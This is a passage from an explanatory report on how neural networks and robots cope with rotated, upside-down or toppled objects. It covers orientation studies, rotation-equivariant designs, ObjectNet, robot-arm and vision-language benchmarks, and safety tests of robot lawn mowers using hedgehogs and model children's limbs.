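For the first turn, *A* is 1 − 20/180 = 0.89. *E* is 0 because a vertical axis is at right angles to a level line of sight. The upside-down view in the last row is 180 degrees from the trained view, the largest turn possible, so *A* is 0. But it shows the same parts of the object, and networks tended to handle such views better than those from a quarter-turn about the vertical. *E* cannot replace *A* because it ignores the size of the turn, so turns of 5 and 175 degrees about the same axis have the same *E*.

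Neither *A* nor *E* accounts for outlines. If the camera moves from directly above an airplane to directly below it, both scores are 0, although the outline is the same in mirror image. The formula therefore has two silhouette terms, which recompute *A* and *E* after giving every trained view a similar half-turn.

The formula passes each of the four scores through an S-shaped curve, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and then adds up the results. Cooper and colleagues tuned the curves' twelve constants so that the predictions followed the measured accuracies as closely as possible. The correlation between predictions and measurements was above 0.8 in every experiment (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly in step). Some of this agreement comes from the tuning, but random predictions and predictions that marked only the trained band had very low correlations.

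A correlation of 0.8 means the formula accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in accuracy between orientations. It predicts which orientations a network will handle relatively well, but not its actual accuracy. A network could score 90 percent or 30 percent in the bright cells and fit the formula equally closely.

*E* was the better single predictor for the airplanes and cars, but *A* was better for the cube figures, where being close to a trained view mattered more. The silhouette terms added little except where a trained band made the outline useful. As the number of fully seen objects grew, *E* on its own predicted accuracy better and *A* worse, which confirms that the extra accuracy came mainly from in-plane turns.

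### What fully seen objects teach about the others

The network was never trained on the partly seen airplanes in orientations outside their band, so it must have learned something from the fully seen airplanes that also applied to them. Cooper and colleagues looked for it in the network's second-to-last layer. Each artificial neuron in this layer outputs one number and may respond strongly to a particular feature, such as an engine or a tail fin.

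For each neuron and each airplane, the team compared the average response in the trained band, *a*, with the average response in another group of orientations, *b*:

invariance = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

Responses of 0.8 and 0.6 give an invariance of 0.86, and responses of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.5. A neuron that responded equally before and after the turn would score 1. The team counted only cases in which both responses were strong, because two responses near zero could also score highly. The drawback is that this rule also excludes neurons that respond strongly in the band and not at all elsewhere, which are the clearest examples of neurons that are not invariant to the turn.

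Invariance was higher for the orientations that the networks handled well, and experiments with higher invariance also had higher accuracy. The invariance for partly seen objects followed that for fully seen ones, usually to within about 0.1. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the objects share features. While the network learns the fully seen airplanes, a neuron comes to respond to a tail fin at many angles, and it then responds to the similar fin of an airplane that the network has seen at only a few angles. Some of this carries over between very different objects, since networks that had seen more airplanes from every side also did better on cube figures in unseen orientations.

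The evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to silence the invariant neurons and measure the loss of accuracy. Networks also recognised the fully seen airplanes almost perfectly even in orientations where their neurons' responses varied a lot, so recognition does not always require invariance. The study covers three types of object and fairly small networks, most of them trained from scratch. The training from scratch is less of a concern because a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet behaved in much the same way.

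It is less clear why the learning carries over to in-plane turns but hardly at all to others. The views withheld for some airplanes contain enough information to tell airplanes apart, because the networks learned to do so with the airplanes they saw in every orientation. Cooper and colleagues suspect the cause is self-occlusion, in which a turn hides some parts of an object behind others. *Equivariant Latent Alignment via Flow Matching under Group Symmetries* (2026), a paper on generating new views of objects, notes that out-of-plane turns also change the object's area and shape in the picture, while in-plane turns preserve both.

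Tests of larger networks fit this explanation. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested models including DINOv2 and DINOv3 on pairs of pictures in which the second showed either the same object after a 3D rotation or its mirror image. The task became harder as the rotation grew more complex and as more of the object was hidden. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because comparing two pictures is different from naming an object.

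### When in-plane turns do not carry over

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, found that networks can fail to apply what they learn about rotation from some classes to others, even for in-plane rotations. They rotated handwritten digits in eight steps of 45 degrees and trained networks on everything except the upright version of one digit. Three network designs did much worse on the missing upright digit than on other new images. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help, but rotating the digits in smaller steps did.

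Their theory, which is exact only for networks with infinitely wide layers, explains this by similarity. Such a network classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images, and a large rotation can make one digit look more like another. Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The network succeeds if the digits differ enough from one another and the training images include rotations close to the missing one. Otherwise, they argue, it cannot learn from the other nine digits that rotating a digit does not change which digit it is.

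That seems to contradict the airplane experiments, where networks recognised partly seen airplanes after large in-plane turns. One of Perin and Deny's tests suggests an explanation. A convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, made few errors on the missing view if it averaged each filter's responses over the whole picture before answering. Perin and Deny speculate that this works because rotated copies of a digit keep similar local details. ResNet-18 also ends with such averaging, and airplanes, unlike digits, share many parts. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Cooper and colleagues also tested a transformer, a design that usually lacks this step, and it showed the same pattern as their other networks.

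Developers shouldn't count on a network to learn to handle rotation from a few well-photographed objects. They can teach it directly in three common ways.

### Rotating the training images

The easiest method is augmentation, in which a program makes altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. To cover new orientations, the program rotates each image by a random angle. The copies cover in-plane rotations of every view in the collection, but they can't add a side of the object that no photograph shows.

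Cooper and colleagues tried this on their airplanes. Accuracy became high for orientations that are in-plane rotations of trained ones, but stayed at or below chance for the rest. Abbas and Deny saw a milder form of the same limit in the EfficientNet networks, whose training had included rotated images. These networks performed very well when the whole image was rotated, but less well when the object was rotated against an upright background or out of plane.

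*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) measured how different amounts of rotation affect VMamba, a recent network design. The training set had 130,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet categories. The table gives the percentage of test photographs classified correctly when upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The last row is for a network with rotation built into its design.

| Network and training rotations | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
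|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, none | 87.96 | 76.44 | 74.86 | 76.84 |
| VMamba, up to 30° either way | 87.80 | 77.82 | 75.72 | 76.96 |
| VMamba, up to 120° either way | 86.52 | 84.20 | 79.12 | 83.28 |
| VMamba, any angle | 86.50 | 85.34 | 85.18 | 85.00 |
| EQ-VMamba, none | 88.54 | 88.54 | 88.54 | 88.54 |

Training with small rotations hardly helped with large ones. After training with rotations of up to 120 degrees, performance still dipped at 180 degrees, the only tested angle outside that range. Training with rotations of any angle removed most of the loss but lowered performance on upright photographs by about 1.5 points.

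Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many of the pictures are turned. Training with every angle raised average accuracy on the three turned tests from 76.0 to 85.2 percent. If those three turns are equally common, this training reduces total errors once more than about 14 percent of pictures are turned. If only one picture in a thousand showed an overturned object, the training would increase total errors, though the errors it prevented might be the more serious ones.

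Other studies found very different losses of accuracy. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from scratch on nine collections of between 3,300 and 262,000 images. Adding copies of the training images rotated by quarter-turns lowered its accuracy on unrotated test images by 7.71 points on average. Accuracy fell from 29.1 to 16.0 percent on photographs of aircraft, but by less than a point on microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up. With few images to learn from, the network evidently relies on objects being upright, and the rotated copies remove that clue.

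At the other extreme, *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026) reports strong robustness to unseen orientations, with little loss of performance on the original poses. The networks in that study estimate a person's 3D posture from the positions of the joints in a picture, so their input doesn't include the background or skin texture.

Lidar and depth cameras record points in space instead of a flat picture. A program can rotate these points about any axis, so augmentation is not limited to in-plane turns. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tested this on 40 categories of 3D shapes. Training with very wide rotations about all three axes made networks accurate over the full range of angles, but it lowered the accuracy of one network, DGCNN, from 95.0 to 84.7 percent on clean test shapes and from 87.3 to 72.0 percent on shapes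 with random noise added to the points. The shapes in this test have points on every side. A single depth camera records only the surfaces that face it, so a rotated object in real sensor data would still be missing its back.

### Building rotation into the network

A designer can also make a network treat rotated pictures alike from the start. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so when an object moves left in the picture, the filter's response moves left too. A rotation-equivariant network also applies each filter at several rotations, usually 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

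Suppose the four versions of one filter give responses of 5, 1, 0 and 2. After the picture is turned by 90 degrees, they give 2, 5, 1 and 0. Only the order has changed, so the average is still 2. An answer that depends only on such averages can't change when the picture is turned by 90 degrees, even if the network was never trained on rotated pictures.

EQ-VMamba, in the last row of the table above, works on this principle. It scored 88.54 percent at all four angles without any rotated training images, using about a third as many adjustable weights as VMamba. The exact guarantee covers only quarter-turns, but EQ-VMamba was also much more robust than the ordinary network at angles in between. A simpler way to get the same guarantee is to run an ordinary network on all four turned copies of a picture and average its answers. With a network small enough to keep the total computation about equal,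 this method scored 84.50 percent on upright images, compared with 88.58 percent for EQ-VMamba under the same training.

*GC-LIF* (2026) compared two remedies, training on rotated images and using an equivariant network, on five collections of small images. Without rotated training data, an ordinary convolutional network lost 19 to 59 points when the test included quarter-turned images, with the largest losses on written characters. Training with rotations recovered much of the loss. The equivariant version had a higher average score on all five collections without training on rotated images, though on two of them the difference was too small to be certain.

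These gains shrink as training data grows. Hölzl and colleagues built an equivariant version of ConvNeXt with a sixth of the weights. When both versions trained from scratch, the equivariant one was 10.26 points more accurate on average on unrotated test images, and on aircraft it scored 57.0 percent against 29.1. Across the nine collections, its lead followed the line

lead in points = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of training images).

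That gives the equivariant version a lead of about 14 points with 10,000 images, 4 points with 100,000, and none with about 267,000. When both versions first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the equivariant one finished 2.84 points behind. Most commercial systems start from a network trained on at least that many images, which may help explain why few of them use equivariant designs. The test images were unrotated, so the comparison doesn't show how the two versions would do on turned objects.

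Hölzl and colleagues also found that discarding information about which way up things are can make a network less accurate. The last layer of their equivariant network had separate weights for each of the four filter orientations, so it could still exploit the fact that most photographs are upright. When they replaced these weights with their average, accuracy fell by 9.19 points for the networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points for those pretrained on ImageNet. The more accurate design therefore does not guarantee that a rotated picture will get the same label.

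All these designs deal with rotations of the whole image. The guarantee doesn't cover an object that tips over while its background stays level. If an object turns to show a side that was hidden, rearranging the network's responses to the earlier view can't supply the missing information about that side. Perin and Deny point out that designers can't easily build in a symmetry that acts on the object instead of directly on the image.

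Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a network to learn the effect of a turn from examples. The network converts a picture of a digit into 70 numbers, and a learned operation on these numbers represents a turn of 36 degrees. To classify a new picture, the program applies the operation each possible number of times, finds the turn that brings the result closest to stored examples of upright digits, and identifies the digit from that result. They trained the network on turns of up to 72 degrees in either direction. Beyond that range, it stayed nearly as accurate, while an ordinary network of the same size became much less accurate.

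In principle the same method could work for turns in depth, and Dinh and Deny cite earlier work in which learned operations imitated such turns. But nobody has yet shown that it can recognise objects at orientations outside the training range in large collections of realistic images. The digits were an easy case, and Dinh and Deny left out the 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6.

### Rendering objects from all sides

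Filling the holes in Cooper and colleagues' maps requires training pictures of the missing sides. A renderer can supply them if there are enough 3D models. Abbas and Deny wrote in 2022 that rendering as many images as the largest photo collections contain would require a very large database of high-quality 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

Rendered images also show only objects that somebody has modelled. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on difficult poses of 30 objects, it learned to recognise those objects but still did poorly on others from the same categories. The airplane maps suggest why, since training on views of some objects from every side did little to help the network recognise out-of-plane views of the rest.

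A factory that prints its own parts doesn't have this problem, because every part starts as a 3D model. In *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining*, Mathioulakis, Radevski and colleagues (2026) wanted to help workers identify parts as they lift them out of a shared bin. They rendered 6,000 models from 24 directions each, making 144,000 images. They then trained networks to produce similar lists of numbers for two views of the same object 30 degrees apart, and different lists for views of different objects. One view in each pair was also rotated by a random angle within the image plane.

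The test used 100 other printed objects, each photographed about ten times through smart glasses while a person turned it by hand. The system had never trained on these objects, but it had their 3D models. It rendered each model from 24 directions, averaged the 24 descriptions, and matched each photograph to the closest average. DINOv2 identified 61.8 percent of the photographs before the extra training and 76.5 percent after. ResNet-50 improved from 35.9 to 59.7 percent.

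Mathioulakis and colleagues thus avoid the difficulty with new objects by giving the system pictures of the objects' unseen sides at the time of use, so it doesn't need retraining. Only part of the gain comes from handling orientation better, because the training also adapted the networks to plain plastic shapes and to the difference between renders and photographs. The photographers generally avoided angles that hid an object's distinguishing features, so the hardest orientations are missing from the test. The system also became worse at recognising some objects after the training.

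Training on renders can also improve vision-language models' answers about orientation in real photographs. *Ultimate3D* (2026) reports a test on 23,224 photographs from ImageNet3D. Before the extra training, the models answered "front" to most questions about which way an object faced. Training on synthetic images raised their accuracy on these questions by 15.2 points on average, with the largest gains for objects seen from behind or at an oblique angle. Accuracy fell on photographs taken from far away, probably because the synthetic distant shots were clean and centred on the object, while real ones are cluttered.

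Varied viewing angles in training images can matter more than realism. *SynGallery* (2026) describes a system trained to recognise paintings from renders of them hanging in rooms. Cutting the camera views from five to a single frontal one lowered the score nearly to that of a system trained only on real photographs. Changes to the lighting, textures and frames made less difference, as did higher resolution. Solid objects would be a harder test, though, because a painting is flat and an oblique view distorts it without revealing a new side.

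Where no 3D model of an object exists, a camera can circle the real object to collect training images. Sommer and colleagues trained a pose-estimation network on their videos of everyday objects. It came within a coarse margin of the true orientation more often than the best general-purpose model, by 8.6 points on HANDAL's tools and utensils and by 18.7 on another collection, Omni6DPose. But on ImageNet3D, networks trained on wide ranges of viewpoints did considerably worse than the network trained on ImageNet3D's own photographs. Most objects in that collection are in their usual poses, so a network does better there if it favors those poses.

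## Household robots: furniture on its side, and animals or children on the ground

Most things in a home stand the usual way up, so a household robot may work for days before it meets a chair on its back or a bottle lying under a table. Rendered pictures only partly show how it will cope, because a real chair has a room around it, uneven light and perhaps a coat over the back.

### Photographs of household objects in assigned poses

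ObjectNet, the collection of photographs that paid workers took at home, tests recognition under those conditions. Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They kept 313 after dropping rare or confusing objects and those that people can't easily move or safely handle, such as beds and fire alarms.

The instructions named each object in a few words but showed no picture of it, so as not to steer workers towards a particular kind of mug or chair. The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, which turned from the object's usual pose to the requested one. The box stayed over the camera picture while the worker lined up the object with it. Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. Barbu's team rejected nearly half, including many that showed an object on a computer screen instead of a real one, and kept 50,000.

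The team tested six networks trained on ImageNet, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 classes that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of those classes. ResNet-152, one of the six, labelled 29 percent of the photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 60 to 80 percent on classes such as drills and plungers, but under 5 percent on pitchers and plates. In a preliminary check, seven people identified the objects in the photographs correctly about 95 percent of the time.

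To find out what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rotations for each class by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the results over all classes. Accuracy differed by 20 points between the top and bottom of the ranking. The same procedure gave a gap of 15 points for the camera's viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), which also concerns orientation, and 15 points for the room.

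These gaps are probably too large, and they are not shares of the 40-to-45-point loss. Even if rotation made no difference, some rotations would have higher accuracy by luck, and the ranking would put them first. Luck affects the rotation figure most because each class has only about 160 photographs, or about three for each of the 50 rotations, compared with about 40 for each room. The same problem affects the team's finding that choosing only the better conditions restored most of the lost accuracy. The results show that varying pose, room and viewpoint together makes recognition much harder, but they give only a rough idea of how much rotation contributes.

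Some of the loss came from the objects' surroundings. A later reanalysis gave the networks only the part of each photograph that contained the object, which recovered around 10 to 15 percent of the performance loss. Results improved as the crop tightened from a box around the object to its exact outline. One likely reason is that cropping removes other objects that a network might label instead, such as the table under a cup. Accuracy after cropping was still far below the ImageNet level.

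Retraining on the new photographs helped less than it usually does. When Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152 on 8 photographs from each of the shared classes, its accuracy rose 10 points, from 29 to 39 percent. On 11 other collections, 8 images per class had typically added about 37 points. With 64 photographs per class, accuracy reached 50 percent. However, the team retrained only the network's last layer, so the earlier layers, which pick out features such as handles and rims, had still learned only from ImageNet's photographs.

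Recent networks do much better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores for a family of networks trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos, and for SigLIP2, which was trained on 10 billion images. The table gives the percentage of ObjectNet photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Network | Weights in the image part | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
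| Perception Encoder, small | 0.09 billion | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.32 billion | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| SigLIP2, largest | 1.1 billion | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.88 billion | 88.2 | 79.0 |

The large network scored 85.4 percent on ImageNet, slightly less than on ObjectNet's shared classes. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the network had 1,000 labels to choose from on ImageNet, but the old gap of 40 points has clearly gone. The scores for all 313 ObjectNet classes are a better guide to performance in a home, where a robot is likely to meet objects outside the 113 classes that ImageNet includes. On all 313, the best network still mislabels about one photograph in five, and the smallest, which would fit most easily on a robot's own computer, mislabels about two in five. These totals combine every rotation, so they don't show how many of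 the remaining errors come from unusual poses.

### Turning a robot's cameras upside down

A robot that tidies a kitchen also has to work out where things are and how to move its arm towards them. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on these abilities with 1,708 five-option multiple-choice questions about pictures from robots' cameras. At least two cameras photographed each scene, and some of the robots had two arms, with one camera in the head and one on each gripper. People answered 91.0 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-5, answered 56.4 percent correctly. Random guessing gave 19.7 percent.

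The team then turned the pictures from the head and fixed cameras upside down, but not those from the grippers. The right answers stayed the same, because the questions define directions by gravity and by where the camera points, not by the edges of the picture. GPT-5's overall score fell by 18.7 points. The table shows its percentage of correct answers for each type of question.

| Type of question | Normal | Upside down |
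|---|---|---|
| Placing objects in 3D space | 82.4 | 26.5 |
| Choosing a sequence of movements | 79.4 | 47.6 |
| Choosing the next movement | 68.4 | 40.6 |
| Comparing distances to the gripper | 55.2 | 30.4 |
| Choosing a path for the arm | 54.5 | 53.5 |
| Working out where a camera is | 44.1 | 25.0 |
| Choosing a grip | 39.2 | 44.5 |
| Finding the same object in another view | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| All questions | 56.4 | 37.7 |

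GPT-5's score fell most on questions about positions and directions. It hardly changed for choosing a path and rose slightly for choosing a grip and for finding the same object in another view. Finding the same object is the closest of these tasks to recognition, but GPT-5 already scored not far above chance on it, so its score had little room to fall. The test is therefore better evidence of how well GPT-5 judges space than of how well it names objects.

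The scores of weaker models barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, went from 20.8 to 19.7 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini went from 24.0 to 23.9 percent. Feng and colleagues explain that these models were mostly guessing even on the upright pictures, so turning the pictures over couldn't lower their scores much. A small drop is a good sign only if the model did well on the upright pictures.

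Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's loss to training on mostly upright pictures, but the test's design may have added to it. The gripper cameras still showed the scene the right way up, so the views contradicted one another. The team also calls the change a vertical flip. If this means they mirrored the picture top to bottom instead of rotating it by 180 degrees, the models saw scenes that no real camera could produce.

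Feng's team points out that upside-down cameras are manageable in practice, because engineers decide how to mount a camera and can rotate its images upright before the model receives them. Those steps don't help when the camera is level and the object has fallen over, hiding some of its parts.

A second camera can show some of what the first one misses. GPT-5 answered 36.3 percent of the questions about distance correctly with one view and 55.2 percent with all the views. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the extra views. In a sample of errors, Feng and colleagues found that models often relied on a single camera or assumed that an object at the bottom right of one picture must be at the bottom right of another.

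GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested newer ones on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including folding, rotation and 3D views. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6 percent of the standard puzzles and 80.6 percent of the out-of-distribution ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3 and 48.7 percent. The newer models would probably lose less accuracy than GPT-5 with an inverted camera, though abstract puzzles are only indirect evidence of how well they would interpret pictures of a cluttered table.

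Another of Feng's tests may matter more for a robot in a home. For seven of the eight types of question, the team replaced the right answer with "None of the above", so the other four options were all wrong. GPT-5 chose "None of the above" only 13.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4o less than 1 percent. If a robot with this tendency fails to recognise the bottle it is looking for because the bottle is lying on its side, it will probably choose something else.

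### Robot arms and toppled bottles

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior in a real robot. The robot was a single arm with a two-finger gripper beside a table, with one camera behind its shoulder and another on its wrist. It was controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the researchers put one grocery item on the table and asked for a different one, the three models Pi-0, Pi-0 FAST and Pi-0.5 picked up the wrong item, often more than 75 percent of the time.

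Vo's team argues that these models lose part of their ability to connect words with objects when they are trained only to produce movements. Their alternative separates recognition from movement. One network outlines every object in the picture, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, picks out the outlines that match the instruction. The program blanks out everything else and converts what remains into a depth map, which shows the object's shape without its colours. Finally, a vision-language-action model moves the arm.

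The wrist camera often sees objects from above or at a slant, while Qwen3-VL learned mostly from pictures of upright objects seen from the front. Vo and colleagues therefore have the model find the object first in the shoulder camera's picture. The program cuts the object out of that picture and gives the cutout to the model as a reference for finding the same object in the wrist camera's picture. The model can then compare two pictures instead of naming an object from an unfamiliar angle.

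The team trained the arm with 2,000 demonstrations in which a person steered it to pick up one of eight upright grocery items and put the item in a bin. To test it on toppled objects, they added 600 demonstrations with bottles of olive oil, ketchup and mustard lying on their backs or sides. They retrained only the part that moves the arm and left the recognition stages unchanged. The table gives success rates, with margins of error, for different numbers of other objects present.

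| Other objects on the table | Upright | Toppled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8 ± 9.3 | 93.6 ± 3.5 |
| 1 | 92.7 ± 4.4 | 89.3 ± 4.1 |
| 4 | 85.0 ± 6.9 | 87.8 ± 7.5 |
| 7 | 79.2 ± 9.4 | 73.9 ± 8.1 |

The differences between upright and toppled objects are all within the margins of error. Clutter had a bigger effect. Seven extra objects lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points for upright items and 20 for toppled ones. The success rate of ordinary vision-language-action models, which receive the whole picture, fell below 10 percent as the team added objects to the upright scenes.

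The recognition stages handled toppled bottles without any training on the 600 new demonstrations, which is encouraging for recognition. The result is weaker evidence about the robot as a whole, because the arm had practised on toppled bottles before the test, and on only three kinds. In a home, someone would have to provide such demonstrations for every kind of object, or the robot would have to work out for itself how to grip a bottle on its side.

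Most of the failures that Vo and colleagues describe happened after the system had found the right object, when the bottle slipped out of the gripper or the gripper knocked into it. Less often, one bottle partly hid another and the system treated the two as one. These failures would matter more in a kitchen, where the bottle might be glass and break, than in a laboratory, where the robot can try again.

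Taking new pictures more often reduces such accidents. Vo's robot made ten movements a second. With four other objects on the table, it picked up the right object in 87 percent of attempts when it took new pictures every ten movements, and in 56 percent when it took them every twenty. With the longer interval, it more often overshot and hit the object.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found larger losses when they varied seven aspects of simulated scenes, including the lighting. Modest changes cut success rates from 95 percent to below 30 percent, and the models were especially sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A new viewpoint changes the orientation of every object in the picture, which may make objects harder to recognise, but a model can also fail when it does recognise them. If it has learned to move the arm left when a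 cup appears on the left of the picture, it will reach for the wrong place after the camera moves. Fei and colleagues also found that models tend to ignore the written instruction, which is consistent with Vo's robot picking up the wrong items.

A humanoid robot would face both difficulties at once, because its head camera tilts when it bends down, often to pick up something that has fallen over. Sensors in its joints can measure the camera's tilt, so software can correct that part of the problem. Vo tested a robot arm at a laboratory table and Fei tested simulated robots, so we can't tell from either experiment how often a humanoid would fail in a home.

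### Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers

Many households already own a robot vacuum cleaner. Models with a camera see the room from a few centimetres above the floor, a height from which people rarely take photographs. The things they most need to avoid, such as cables and pet waste, have no usual way up, so their varied shapes are probably a bigger problem for recognition than their orientation. If the vacuum fails to recognise a cable, its brush may jam, and if it fails to recognise pet waste, it may spread it across the carpet. A false alarm leaves a patch of floor dirty. Robot vacuums are light and slow, so their mistakes seldom hurt anyone.

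Robot lawn mowers have rotating blades and often run unattended. Many older models detect an obstacle only by running into it, using either a collision sensor or a circuit that measures the current in the wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the way. According to the British consumer organisation Which?, many newer ones have a front camera for identifying obstacles. Only mowers with a camera can fail to recognise something by sight. A mower with only a contact sensor may respond differently to a standing animal and a lying one, but because of the animal's height or weight rather than its appearance.

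### Hedgehogs in three positions, then six

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 216 tests of 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs from Danish rehabilitation centres. Each mower drove at four hedgehogs of different sizes, each placed in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, as if curled up in defence; on its side with its belly to the mower; and standing facing the mower.

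The mowers avoided hedgehogs only after touching them. In 107 tests, the mower bumped into the hedgehog and turned away. In 28 it drove onto the hedgehog but the blades did not break the skin, and in 45 the blades wounded it. In the remaining 36 it passed over a young hedgehog small enough to fit under the blades. The wounds ranged from small punctures to lost limbs and, in one case, a partial decapitation. Rasmussen's team considers that any of these wounds, if untreated, could have killed a live hedgehog.

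The study is almost entirely about contact sensors. All 18 mowers could sense contact, eight with collision sensors and ten through the current in their wheel motors. Four also had ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects by their echoes. Only one had a camera, apparently the Robomow RS635 PRO, judging by the number of tests counted under "camera vision". Its blades wounded the hedgehog in 3 of 11 tests (27 percent), excluding one in which the mower passed over a young hedgehog, compared with 25 percent for the mowers without cameras. Eleven tests of one model are too few to show whether cameras help, and the mower's software may not have been designed to detect animals.

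The numbers were also too small to compare the three positions reliably, so Rasmussen and colleagues pooled them. They later tested 19 mowers and six positions in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023). Two positions were lying on the side, two were standing in line with the mower, and two were standing at an angle to it. None of the mowers had a camera, but several had ultrasonic sensors and one had radar.

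The hedgehog's position had no clear effect on the risk of injury, though injuries tended to be slightly more common when it stood at an angle. Height mattered more. The risk rose up to about 7 centimetres and then fell, perhaps because a mower is more likely to bump into a taller animal than to climb over it. Once, a mower turned away before touching the hedgehog, but it drove onto it when the team repeated the test. The team suspects that the mower had first detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

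From these results, Rasmussen and colleagues designed a standard safety test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog. Each mower would drive at each dummy 60 times, 20 head-on and 20 from each of two angles. A single wound would mean failure, and a mower could earn a "safe" label only if it never drove onto a dummy. The dummies always stand upright, partly because a rigid dummy can't curl up and partly because live hedgehogs seldom lay on their sides when a mower with disabled blades approached them in the *Facing Danger* experiments.

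That design suits contact sensors, but it could mislead buyers of a mower with a camera. The planned dummy has no head, and its front and back are the same. A network trained on photographs of hedgehogs might not recognise it, even if it recognised real hedgehogs well. Another network might recognise the standing dummy but miss a hedgehog curled into a ball. A test for cameras would need a dummy that looks like a hedgehog from every side, both standing and curled up.

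### Model feet, arms and fingers

Tests with models of children's limbs come closer to showing a failure caused by pose. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, used model feet and fingers to simulate accidents with eight mowers. The Star (2018) reported that all eight detected a standing child, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the model feet. The unfamiliar pose may explain the difference, but a contact sensor could also produce it, because a standing child's leg blocks the front of the mower, while a crawling child's foot lies low enough for the mower to climb over.

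Arms and fingers are at greater risk. The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* (2022) reports on another test of eight mowers, in which experts concluded that a toddler who got an arm, hand or fingers in the way would more than likely suffer severe injuries. The online retailer Galaxus describes a Stiftung Warentest trial in which no mower injured a model of a child's foot, because sensors stopped the blades in time, but almost all cut the arm. An arm on the grass is thin and offers little resistance, which may explain why it was cut when the foot was not. The exception was Einhell's Freelexo. One version of it has a camera, but that isn't enough to conclude that a camera prevented the injury.

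As reported, none of these results separates mowers with cameras from mowers with only contact sensors. They show that a child's position can determine whether a mower stops, but not that any mower failed to recognise a child by sight. The same is true of a 2025 magazine test, listed in Digitec's *Robot mower tested*, of eight mowers that navigate by satellite, camera or laser. One of the eight failed for safety reasons.

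Consumer organisations still mostly test robot lawn mowers with a fake foot. Which?'s *How we test robot lawn mowers* describes placing a model foot, wearing a training shoe, in the mower's path. Consumer NZ also uses a fake foot and penalises any mower that keeps moving forward and cutting. Such tests work well for contact sensors, which respond the same way whether the foot is on its own or part of a child's body. A camera would rarely record a shoe alone on a lawn in normal use, and a mower that stops for one may not stop for a toddler lying in the grass. To test mowers that rely on cameras, testers would need whole figures that stand, crawl and lie at different angles to the mower.

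A camera mower has an easier task than a network that must name what it sees, because to stop safely it only has to detect that something ahead is not grass, whichever way up that thing is. Even this simpler check can fail. Galaxus' *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* describes two camera mowers, from Einhell and Worx, that were supposed to stay on the lawn by mowing only what is green. They had trouble wherever the border around the lawn was too narrow, and one tended to head for the neighbour's side. This was a failure of recognition, not orientation, and the consequences were minor.

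### What limits the injuries

The most effective protections in the hedgehog tests did not depend on the mower recognizing the animal. Pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, wounded the hedgehog in 18 of 130 tests (14 percent), compared with 27 of 50 (54 percent) for fixed blades. Mowers with a skid plate, a guard that shields the blades from below, wounded it in one of 38 tests. All four of these mowers were Husqvarnas with pivoting blades, so the plate may not be the only reason for the low rate. The 2023 tests found no clear effect of any technical feature, but only two of those 19 mowers had fixed blades.

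European safety rules also require the blades to stop when something lifts or tilts the mower. This is probably why some of the hedgehogs that mowers drove onto escaped with a few cut spines. But the blades took up to a few seconds to stop, and a thin arm or a finger may reach them without lifting the mower.

Low speed gives animals and people some time to move. Husqvarna told Rasmussen and colleagues that its mowers have top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute, depending on the model, while a hedgehog can run at 50. But low speed doesn't help a hedgehog that curls up instead of running, or a child who reaches towards the machine. Rasmussen's team advises owners to check the lawn before mowing and to run the mower only by day, when most hedgehogs are asleep. Children are most likely to be in the garden during the day, so for families, checking the lawn matters more than the choice of hour.

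## Warehouse picking robots: jumbled goods in bins

Robots that pick goods from storage bins, or totes, encounter overturned objects far more often than household robots do, because things go into a tote wherever they fit. A packet of tea may lie face down under a bottle, or stand on end so that only its lid is visible to the camera above. Unlike a home, a warehouse usually has a record of which products are in each tote, so the robot has to choose among perhaps ten names instead of thousands.

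### One pick, from tote to tray

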